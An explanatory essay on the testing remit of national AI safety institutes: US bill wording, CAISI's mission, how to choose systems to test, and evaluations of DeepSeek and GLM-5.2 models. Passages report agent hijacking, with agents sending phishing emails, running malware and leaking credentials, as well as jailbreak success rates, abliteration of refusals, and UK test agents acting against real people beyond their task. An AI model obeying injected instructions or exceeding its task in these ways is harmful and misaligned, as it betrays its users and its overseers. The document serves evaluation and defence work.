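# Evaluating AI systems from public and voluntarily provided information: the testing remit of a national AI safety institute

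## What the testing remit says and what its terms mean

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and advises on their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed, and many of the institutes now compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They work mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of private companies build. Most institutes have no legal authority over these companies, so they can test only what anyone can buy or download and what a developer agrees to show them. Some institutes have dropped "safety" from their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one has changed its name twice.

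The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178), a U.S. Senate bill, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute under the official who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. Section 101 lists twenty functions for the institute under research, implementation and operations. The testing remit is the first implementation function. The institute was to use "publicly available and voluntarily provided information" to conduct evaluations "to assess the impacts of artificial intelligence systems" and to develop guidelines and practices for "safe development, deployment, and use" of AI.

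### Information and evaluation

The bill defines sixteen terms but not "publicly available", "voluntarily provided", "evaluation" or "impacts", so an institute working under it would have had to decide in practice what those four meant.

Publicly available information is information that anyone can obtain. It includes documents such as incident reports and system cards, which are developers' reports of their own tests of a model. It also has to include the models themselves, because otherwise the remit would only allow the institute to read documents. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters, and run it on their own computers. Most other commercial models are available to anyone who pays for access.

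Voluntarily provided information is what a developer chooses to share. The most valuable item is usually early access, which lets the institute test a model before its public release (pre-deployment testing). Developers may also share internal test results, data on how customers use a product, or details of safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals and filters. The developer also decides when to share information and can stop sharing it.

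An evaluation here is a test or study with a stated method. The bill names one type, red-teaming, which means structured attempts to make a system fail or misbehave. The committee that revised the 2024 bill defined AI systems and AI models separately. A system produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of given objectives, and a model is one component of a system. In a commercial chatbot, the model is the trained network, and the system adds the company's instructions, filters and tools. Testers who download an open-weight model are testing the model itself, while those who pay for a subscription are testing a system with its safeguards, and may learn little from a refusal about what the bare model can do.

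### Capability and impact

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do under stated conditions. An impact evaluation examines what a system's use changes for people, organisations or society. An example with invented figures shows how much the two can differ.

For example, testers might give a model 100 programs, each with one flaw they already know about, and allow it two hours of computing time on each. If the model finds 40 of the flaws and writes working attack code for 15, that is a capability result for those programs, that time limit and the elicitation used. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, training and computing budget with which testers try to bring out the model's best performance. With better tools or ten hours per program, the model might find 60 flaws.

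The developer then releases the model, and the question becomes whether criminals break into more computers than they would have done otherwise. Suppose that companies running the kind of software the model handles well suffered 100 break-ins in the three months before release and 130 in the three months after. The model did not necessarily cause all 30 of the extra ones. If companies running software that the model handles badly went from 100 to 120 over the same months, something else was pushing break-ins up everywhere. Taking the second change from the first gives the estimate:

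(130 − 100) − (120 − 100) = 10 extra break-ins.

Even that figure rests on the assumption that the two groups of companies would have followed the same path if the developer had never released the model.

The capability score does not even show whether break-ins will rise or fall. If companies use the same model to find and repair flaws in their own software before anyone exploits them, break-ins might fall. The outcome depends on who gets access, how well the safeguards hold and how fast people install repairs, and a score of 40 out of 100 measures none of these. An uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without AI help, gets somewhat closer to measuring impact because it measures a change in what people can do, but it does not count break-ins either.

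Testers can measure a capability before release if they have access to the model. Evidence of impact mostly arrives after release, and developers or victims hold much of it. Developers know how customers use their products, and victims may prefer to keep quiet. Limiting an institute to public and volunteered information therefore restricts the study of impacts more than the testing of capabilities. S. 4178, as introduced, listed "regular benchmarking and capability evaluations" among the research functions and put the assessment of impacts under implementation.

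Since then, official attention has gone mainly to capability. President Trump's executive order of June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed three departments to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. It also created a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute fixes. It did not assign any agency to find out whether break-ins rise or fall as a result.

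### How the wording changed

Senators reintroduced the bill as the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, with a different remit. Most of the changes to the remit date from July 2024, when the Senate Commerce Committee replaced the whole text of the 2024 bill. The committee reported the new version to the full Senate that December.

| | U.S. Senate bill, April 2024 | Same bill as the committee reported it, December 2024 | U.S. Senate bill, February 2026 |
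|---|---|---|---|
| Information | "publicly available and voluntarily provided" | "publicly available or voluntarily provided" | "publicly available or voluntarily provided" |
| Task | evaluations "to assess the impacts of" AI systems | "assessing" AI systems | "assessing" AI systems |
| Guidance | for "safe" development, deployment and use | for "reliable and secure" development, deployment and use | to "measure and improve the secure" development, deployment and use |

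The committee cut "impacts" and "safe" on July 31, 2024, with the bill's lead sponsor, Maria Cantwell, in the chair. Those cuts cannot be attributed to the Trump administration, which dislikes the vocabulary of AI safety but took office nearly six months later, in January 2025. Only the removal of "reliable" is new in 2026.

The change from "and" to "or" is the most useful of the edits. Read literally, "and" could require the institute to use both kinds of information in every assessment, so a developer could block an assessment by providing no information. A court would probably not have read it so strictly, but "or" removes the doubt. The institute could assess a foreign open-weight model without speaking to the company that made it. It could also base an assessment on confidential material alone, but outside researchers could not then repeat the work.

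Dropping "impacts" takes away the duty to find out what happens once people use a system. The cut was no slip of the pen, because the committee removed several neighbouring functions along with it:

- developing tools for tracking incidents in which AI systems cause harm
- sharing incident data with allies
- writing guidelines to keep AI systems from violating privacy and other rights
- evaluating foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products run) for their effects in those products

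In a function about working with industry on defences, "risks and negative impacts" became "the reliability of artificial intelligence systems". The new wording does not forbid impact studies. The original functions "are as follows", while those in the committee's version and in S. 3952 "include the following", which leaves the list open. Under S. 3952, a director could argue that studying job losses or fraud counts as assessing AI systems, but would not be required to study them.

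The move from "safe" to "secure" narrows the institute's guidance. Security is mostly about attackers who steal a model, trick it, or use it as a weapon, while safety also covers harm that involves no attacker. If a medical chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a drug, guidance on safe or reliable use should address it, but guidance on secure use need not. The U.S. Senate's 2026 bill brings reliability back in a later provision, which requires the centre to document tools that assess "reliability, accuracy, and robustness", but documenting tools is a smaller job than setting out good practice.

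### What the remit withholds

The institute could not make a developer cooperate under any of these versions. It could not demand a model or a document, delay a release, order a repair or impose a fine. S. 3952 contains a rule of construction, a clause on how courts should read an act, under which the director gains no enforcement authority that did not exist the day before enactment. A similar clause for the bill's separate programme of testing facilities also protects companies from having to disclose trade secrets, confidential business information or privileged material.

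The main House bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), or H.R. 9363, has no sentence about public and voluntarily provided information but reaches much the same result through voluntary agreements. The centre's director would set up a process for these agreements, under which the centre could evaluate systems for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The bill confers no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", and it bars governments from using what a developer shares to regulate that developer.

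Those agreements are open only to organisations outside a list of foreign adversaries, yet the director must also evaluate systems from the listed countries. Those evaluations would have to rely mostly on public information. They might also use other sources, since the bill requires the director to consult the intelligence agencies and does not limit the centre to public or volunteered information. The House text is less restrictive on this point than either Senate bill.

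Australia's AI Safety Institute, like its US counterpart, has no statutory powers. If its findings warrant compulsion, another body has to impose it.

### How far the bills had got

None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. S. 4178 reached the Senate's calendar on December 18, 2024, and lapsed when that Congress ended sixteen days later. Todd Young, a Republican co-sponsor of that bill, introduced S. 3952 with Cantwell and two others on February 26, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

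According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the House Science Committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363 on June 25, after putting off arguments about the centre's budget and how many technical experts it could hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, expected to have a better idea of the right budget by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. If the bill passes, the section creating the centre would expire after five years. Both bills lapse on January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, unless they become law first.

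Such a text could also be enacted as part of the annual defence authorisation act, to which members of Congress attach all sorts of other legislation. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which H.R. 9363 would amend, became law as one division of the defence act for fiscal 2021. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) recorded that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill for fiscal 2027, while the Senate's version was still the one from its Armed Services Committee. Congress was still working on the bill in early December. A provision on the centre in the final act would have the same force as a separate law.

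### The US centre and its authority

These bills would write into law a body that already exists. NIST housed it as the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

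The centre's next change was a new name, which had little to do with testing. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced, and the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The State Department adopted the new term for emails, speeches and official titles but left legal language unchanged, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026).

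The bills use other names. S. 3952 would create a Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation. H.R. 9363 would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation, although its amendment to the 2020 act's table of contents still has "Standards" instead of "Security".

The official mission has barely moved through the second renaming. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is to:

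- develop guidelines and best practices for security, and help industry to write voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems, and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws, hidden malicious behaviour and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
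- coordinate evaluation work with other federal agencies
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments

In its evaluations for national security, the centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This is a mission for capability and security testing. The part closest to impact is the adoption of foreign systems, which concerns what people use but not what effect it has. The remit in S. 3952 also appears to draw on the statement. Lutnick's centre was to write "guidelines and best practices to measure and improve the security of AI systems", and the guidance clause of the 2026 bill uses nearly the same words.

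No statute establishes the centre, so it relies on the authority of NIST, of which it is a unit. Section 22A of NIST's founding act gives the agency a standing legal mandate on AI. The U.S. Code traces that section to the 2020 initiative act, and NIST wrote its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework under section 22A. Congress has also funded the centre, appropriating up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, as Roll Call reported. For access to models, the centre relies on developers' consent, because an agency needs no special power to accept a model that a company offers it.

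The June executive order does not mention the centre. It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and it disclaims any mandatory licensing. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge, and has them consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The centre still has a part in the administration's testing of models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

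A Commerce Secretary set up the centre by announcement, so a later one could undo it the same way, and control of it has already shifted without a vote in Congress. In October, Reuters cited a report in The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months earlier, and that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House. H.R. 9363 would place the centre inside NIST by law, but would also let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move it elsewhere in the department.

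## Choosing which systems and which harms to test

The American bills leave the director to decide which systems to test first, and no institute can test them all. The UK institute (AISI) wrote in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), three months after its launch, that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model. It had about two dozen researchers then. It now has more than 100 technical staff, but its deepest tests still take weeks.

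Some invented figures show how quickly the time runs out. An institute has 30 testers with 44 working weeks a year each, which makes 1,320 person-weeks, and it spends half of them building tests. A deep assessment takes eight people six weeks, and a light automated check takes two people two weeks. The remaining 660 person-weeks would cover ten deep assessments and 45 light checks:

10 × 48 + 45 × 4 = 660.

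An eleventh deep assessment would mean doing twelve fewer light checks. Computing power also limits testing, since running an agent on a task for hours, over many attempts, takes far more of it than asking a system a list of questions.

Testing plans also need spare time for interruptions. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations while several teams worked on security. It could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

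### The UK institute's criteria

In February 2024 the UK institute chose models by estimating the risk that they had harmful capabilities, based on inputs such as expected accessibility and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). It considered both openly released models and those behind access controls. Its definition of advanced AI also included narrow models that could cause harm in one field.

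By the end of its first year the institute was concentrating on systems likely to match or beat the best existing general-purpose models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* concedes that compute is an imperfect way to find them and could miss other risky systems. It also lists moments when a test might be worth running or repeating:

- a model passes the previous best during training or after release
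- the developer adds something significant, such as web search or a way for customers to fine-tune the model
- outsiders discover a new way to bring out capabilities or get around safeguards

An institute has to choose which models to test, which versions of them, and when. A model that looked harmless in March may need another test in September, even if its parameters haven't changed.

The UK institute also described three depths of testing. Light automated checks take one or two weeks, including quality control and reporting. If the results are worrying or surprising, testers spend another week or two on manual work, and a large jump in capability can lead to several weeks of expert red-teaming and uplift studies. This saves staff time, but a model that wrongly passes the light checks gets no further testing. AISI did not yet know how well the light tests predict the results of the deep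 ones. An institute can find out by running the deep assessment on a few models that passed the light checks.

### Triggers for a test

Expected capability is the testing trigger closest to what an institute wants to know, but nobody can be sure of a capability before testing it. Once a model is released, public scores help an institute estimate its capability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. But a general score may not show that a model is very good at biology if it is mediocre at everything else.

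One advantage of selecting systems by training compute is that developers know it early, often before anyone can test the finished model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A testing institute could use the same threshold, but in 2026 it would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released, including some that had pushed the frontier. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's training data that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the year's models fell below 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN,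 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, so the low figure isn't the result of leaving that training out.

An institute that tested only models using more than 10²⁶ operations would have skipped most of the year's Claude releases, though it might still have tested the largest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the biggest Claude models may have used more than that even if most did not. Nesov guesses that one of them, Fable 5.0, took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods get about three times as much out of the same compute. If so, a developer could now build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations, and a fixed threshold would become less useful every time methods improved.

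These are guesses because outsiders cannot see training compute. Nesov had estimated the hardware behind another group of Claude models at about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, then halved the estimate after Anthropic's disclosure. Under a voluntary remit, the reliability of a compute trigger depends on what developers choose to disclose.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would include more models. The investor David Sacks objected to that figure in October, when a draft bill written by Anthropic used it to define frontier models. He argued that the bill would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That objection is serious for a law that puts duties on developers, but it matters much less for an institute without compulsory powers, whose light checks impose nothing on companies.

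Kaplan discusses another possible measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that companies use it to set common limits. Pretraining loss can forecast how strong a model will be after that first stage, but it does not reflect the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Companies also rarely share it.

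The number of users matters more for impact than for capability. A chatbot for teenagers that runs on a two-year-old model would not meet any capability or compute trigger, yet a fault in it could affect millions of people. The UK criterion of expected accessibility comes closest to covering such a case, but it concerns who could use a system, which may be very different from who does. Developers hold the user numbers, and nobody can count the users of a model that people download and copy.

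The US centre treats country of origin as a reason to test a system, because its mission includes a specific focus on adversaries' systems. Origin is a sensible reason to look for hidden malicious behaviour, but it reveals little about capability. Capability gave AISI a better reason to test the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On cyber tasks they did about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. An institute that chooses systems by the seller's nationality could also overlook an American product built on a Chinese model.

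The advantage of testing at a regulator's request is that a body with legal powers is waiting for the results. Supporting regulators is one of the three goals of Australia's AI Safety Institute. But regulators tend to ask about complaints they have received and laws they already enforce, so they are unlikely to ask about a capability that nobody has used yet.

The institute should probably run a light check on any system that meets at least one of these triggers. It should never exclude a system only because it was trained with little compute.

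### Priority harms

| | Harms named as priorities |
|---|---|
| US centre, June 2025 | cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons; security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems |
| UK institute, February 2024 | chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, autonomous systems, societal impacts, weak safeguards |
| UK institute, May 2025 | cyber misuse, dual-use science, autonomous systems, human influence, societal resilience |
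| Australian government, 2026 | near term: harm to children, unsafe medical devices, worker surveillance, unfair automated decisions; frontier: autonomous systems, biological risks, influence on beliefs, misalignment |

Dual-use science is research with both beneficial and harmful uses. Misalignment means a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

The UK institute's early work on societal harms included studying bias. In one experiment, its researchers had a language model recommend careers to invented teenagers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent, but only 13% of the time if they were less affluent. In the less affluent case, it usually recommended becoming a historian. Later in 2024, the societal team also took on criminal misuse and social destabilisation. When the government renamed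 the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Other societal questions stayed on the list. In June 2026 AISI released a benchmark, in five languages, that tests whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask. The institute's newest concern is how companies build their models. Risks now emerge "during AI development itself", according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). AISI returned to the subject on November 29 in its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read parts of it to MPs, and Liam Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The letter warned that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this speeds up development. If so, the system that most needs testing may be one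 that only its developer can use, and an institute that waits for releases will test it too late.

The US centre's work now also extends beyond the three threats in its mission. In October 2026 it and two security agencies published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). The guidance covers incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that break their operator's rules or controls and that neither the operator nor an attacker told them to take.

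Australia's list is the broadest, but it is for the whole government. In his speech *AI Safety Forum*, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, treats near-term harms as work for consumer protection and regulation, and presents the institute as the body for understanding frontier AI. The two institute projects in the speech fit that role, since one studies what goes wrong when many AI agents interact and the other studies how people can oversee very capable systems. The institute also monitors everyday harms and advises the regulators who deal with them.

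### Narrow or broad

AISI says its focus is narrow because the harms it tests for are severe, the government has expertise in areas such as national security, and it does not want to repeat work that others are doing. Another reason is that testers often need highly sensitive information about methods and likely attackers to work out how a capability could lead to an attack, and universities rarely have that information.

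Severity is the hardest of these reasons to weigh. If an attack that would kill a million people has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which would justify a large testing programme. At a chance of one in a million, the expected toll is one death a year. Nobody can estimate the probability well enough to tell the two apart, though an uplift study can at least show whether a model removes one of the obstacles to such an attack.

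A broad list would cover harms that people already face, such as fraud, bad medical advice and unfair automated decisions. These harms do not require a frontier model, and they affect far more people than chemical weapons do. The career experiment needed only invented profiles and a model that anyone could query. Where the law does not mention such harms, as in the American text since "systems" replaced "impacts", the director decides whether to study them.

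How narrow an institute's remit can be depends on who else would cover the remaining harms. Australia can give its institute a fairly narrow remit because medical, consumer and online safety regulators cover much of the rest. In a country where those regulators have no technical staff, the same remit would leave most present harm untested. A reasonable compromise is to keep most deep assessments for severe threats and set aside a fixed share, perhaps a fifth, for regulators' requests and unlisted harms. The American guidance on uninstructed actions shows how soon a list of harms can need additions.

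### A worked selection

Suppose an institute can do one more deep assessment and has three candidates. The first is a closed frontier model whose developer offers access four weeks before release. The second is an open-weight model about six months behind the frontier. The third is a companion chatbot for teenagers that has 20 million users, runs on an older model and worries a consumer regulator.

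Staff score each system from 1 to 5 on capability, on reach and on how much a test result could change. They then estimate access, which is the share of the planned tests they could run. To set the system's priority, they add the three scores and multiply the total by access, so that a system they cannot test gets a priority of zero, however important it is.

| System | Capability | Reach | What a result could change | Access | Priority |
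|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed frontier model | 5 | 3 | 5 | 1.0 | 13.0 |
| Open-weight model | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Companion chatbot | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.6 | 6.6 |

The frontier model scores 5 on what a test result could change because its developer can still strengthen the safeguards before release. Nobody can recall the open-weight model, but testers could use a result to warn the people who defend computer networks. The chatbot loses points on access because a subscription gives testers its answers but no data on how teenagers use it.

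Now the developer of the frontier model withdraws its offer. The institute has to wait for the release and then pay for access like any customer, with the safeguards switched on. Staff cut access to 0.4 and what a result could change to 3:

(5 + 3 + 3) × 0.4 = 4.4.

The open-weight model now ranks first and the frontier model last, although the frontier model is as dangerous as before. Neither ranking changes if any single score changes by one point, so the shift comes from the lost access. Better access would also move the chatbot up. If the regulator can obtain usage data and pass it on, the chatbot's access rises to 0.9 and its total score to 9.9, which puts it ahead of the open-weight model.

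The new order gives a fair idea of where testers can be useful this month, but it is a poor guide to where the danger lies. The institute should keep the original 13 on file beside the 4.4 and reserve some staff time for studying uncooperative developers' models from public information. Otherwise a company could avoid scrutiny by declining to help. If the institute spends a year testing only freely downloadable models and those of willing companies, while serious incidents keep involving other systems, it has been choosing what to test according to access.

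## Evaluating a system from public information alone

An institute can test any model that the public can download or buy, even if the developer declines to help. The UK institute's first published results came from this kind of testing. In April 2024 its researchers tested publicly available models for cyber skills, chemical and biological knowledge, autonomy and the strength of their safeguards. Even basic jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its refusals, got past the safeguards, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024). The US centre has used the method mainly on Chinese models. By August 2026 it had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to the law and policy site Just Security.

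### The procedure

An evaluation from public information has five steps:

1. List everything public about the system, including weights, paid services, documents, incident reports and figures on use.
2. Download the weights, pay for access, or do both.
3. Write down the exact version, where it came from, the date and every setting.
4. Run the same tests on the system and on some reference models, with the same tools and computing budget.
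5. Look for public evidence of how widely people have adopted the system.

Recording the version can be difficult because one model name can cover several different files. The US centre met this problem with GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers. They chose the FP8 version, which stores each parameter in eight bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. They then reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published, one in science and one in mathematics. If their copy had scored much lower than Z.ai's, say 80 instead of 91, they would have suspected a faulty installation and had no reason to trust their other results.

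Giving every model the same conditions also takes some arithmetic. The centre limits how much text an agent can read and write on a task, counted in tokens (short pieces of text). Each token that the model writes counts in full. Each new token that it reads adds 23% of a token to the count, and all the text it reads, repeats included, adds another 2% per token. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, reads a million new ones, and goes over its notes so often that its total reading reaches ten million:

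200,000 + 0.23 × 1,000,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 630,000 weighted tokens.

That agent would reach the centre's limit of 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software faults, but would stay under the limit of a million on PortBench.

Prompts also affect scores. The centre ran the mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. An institute has to decide whether "the same conditions" means one prompt for all models or the best prompt for each, and tell readers which it chose.

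### What each source can establish

| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | What the model does on the tester's own machines | How the developer's app behaves or what data it collects |
| Paid access | What a customer gets on the day of the test | What the model can do without filters, or whether customers will get the same version next week |
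| System cards | Which tests the developer chose to publish, and the scores it claims | What the developer left out, or how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities |
| Safety policies | What the developer has promised to test and to prevent | Whether it kept its promises |
| Incident reports | That something went wrong at least once | How often it goes wrong |
| Download counts | How often people or programs fetched the files | How many people use the model, or for what |

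Results missing from a developer's documents are worth recording. Z.ai published coding scores for GLM-5.2 but no results on cyber capabilities, safeguards or resistance to attacks on agents. The centre noted each gap next to its own findings. Anyone relying on the company's documents would have learned nothing about misuse, though Z.ai may have run those tests without publishing the results.

Safety policies are most useful as checklists. If a company has promised to test each new model for biological risks, the next system card should contain the results. If the results are missing, the institute can publicly ask about them, though the company may have run the tests without publishing them.

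Some of what developers publish cannot be checked, even by someone who has the model's weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* collects such statements. The weights contain no list of the training texts, so an institute can cite these claims only as DeepSeek's account.

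### Open weights and paid access

The first advantage of weights is that they stay the same. Testers can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Another laboratory can then use the checksum to confirm that it has the same model. With paid access, the company can replace the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing the product's name. If a score falls from 60 to 50 between March and June, the tester may never find out why.

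Testers who hold the weights can also run the model as often as they like, because no company can limit their requests, close their account or withdraw the model. The runs still cost money, and the largest models are very expensive to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, so a small institute might have to rent the hardware or ask a partner to run the tests.

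With the weights, researchers can also read the network's intermediate computations, train the model further, or edit out its refusals, a technique known as abliteration. The centre warned that people can do this to GLM-5.2 but did not test an altered copy. Its safeguard results therefore show how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts alone, which is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

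The last advantage is privacy. Stanford HAI points out that people who run a model outside the developer's app or programming interface (API) keep control of their own data. A company that hosts the model can see every question, and could recognise the institute's account and treat it differently, or train the next version on its secret test questions. Questions about weapons or unpatched software flaws may also be too sensitive to send to any outside company.

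Paid access is the only way for the public to test a closed model, and it is often the better way to study a product even when the weights are available. Testers should use a chatbot's app to find out what it tells teenagers, but they need the weights to find out what a criminal could do with the downloaded model. When both are available, an institute should test both and report the results separately.

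### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

In his AI Action Plan, President Trump told the US centre to evaluate frontier models from China, and the centre published its results on DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the findings.

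The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every performance benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

Across 13 performance benchmarks, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, which surprised people who thought of DeepSeek as the cheap option. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. The finding was soon out of date because, according to a news item on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC, DeepSeek already had newer versions that the centre had not tested, with API prices cut by more than half.

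The security tests covered agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads, such as an email, and the agent obeys them instead of its user. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

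The jailbreak figures are rates, which readers can interpret directly, but the other result is a ratio. A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, and a company deciding whether to let an agent read its email needs to know which.

DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

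The testers called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick was less cautious, saying in NIST's announcement that the report showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

### What had changed by the summer of 2026

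By the following spring, the cost result had reversed. In an evaluation published on May 1, CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. V4 Pro's price per token for new input was more than twice GPT-5.4 mini's, so list prices alone would have been a poor guide to the cost of completing tasks.

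The centre also put a figure on how far V4 Pro trailed the American frontier: about eight months. To get it, the centre treated models as students and test tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro's score was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

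In July the centre published its latest broad report on a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The centre judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models varied widely between tests, as these percentage scores show.

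| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

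Opus and Mythos are Anthropic models. The four models score almost the same on the science questions, but on PortBench, which the centre has not made public, two of the American models score nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2's security record was better than DeepSeek's had been. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on it, although software that searched for new attacks succeeded sooner against it than against closed American models. It refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when testers simply told it to build attacks on ten software flaws.

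The scope had also changed. The GLM-5.2 assessment covered capabilities, safeguards and the security of agents, but left out cost, political content and adoption, which the 2025 evaluation had covered. The assessment was therefore a better guide to misuse, but a ministry could not learn from it who was using the model.

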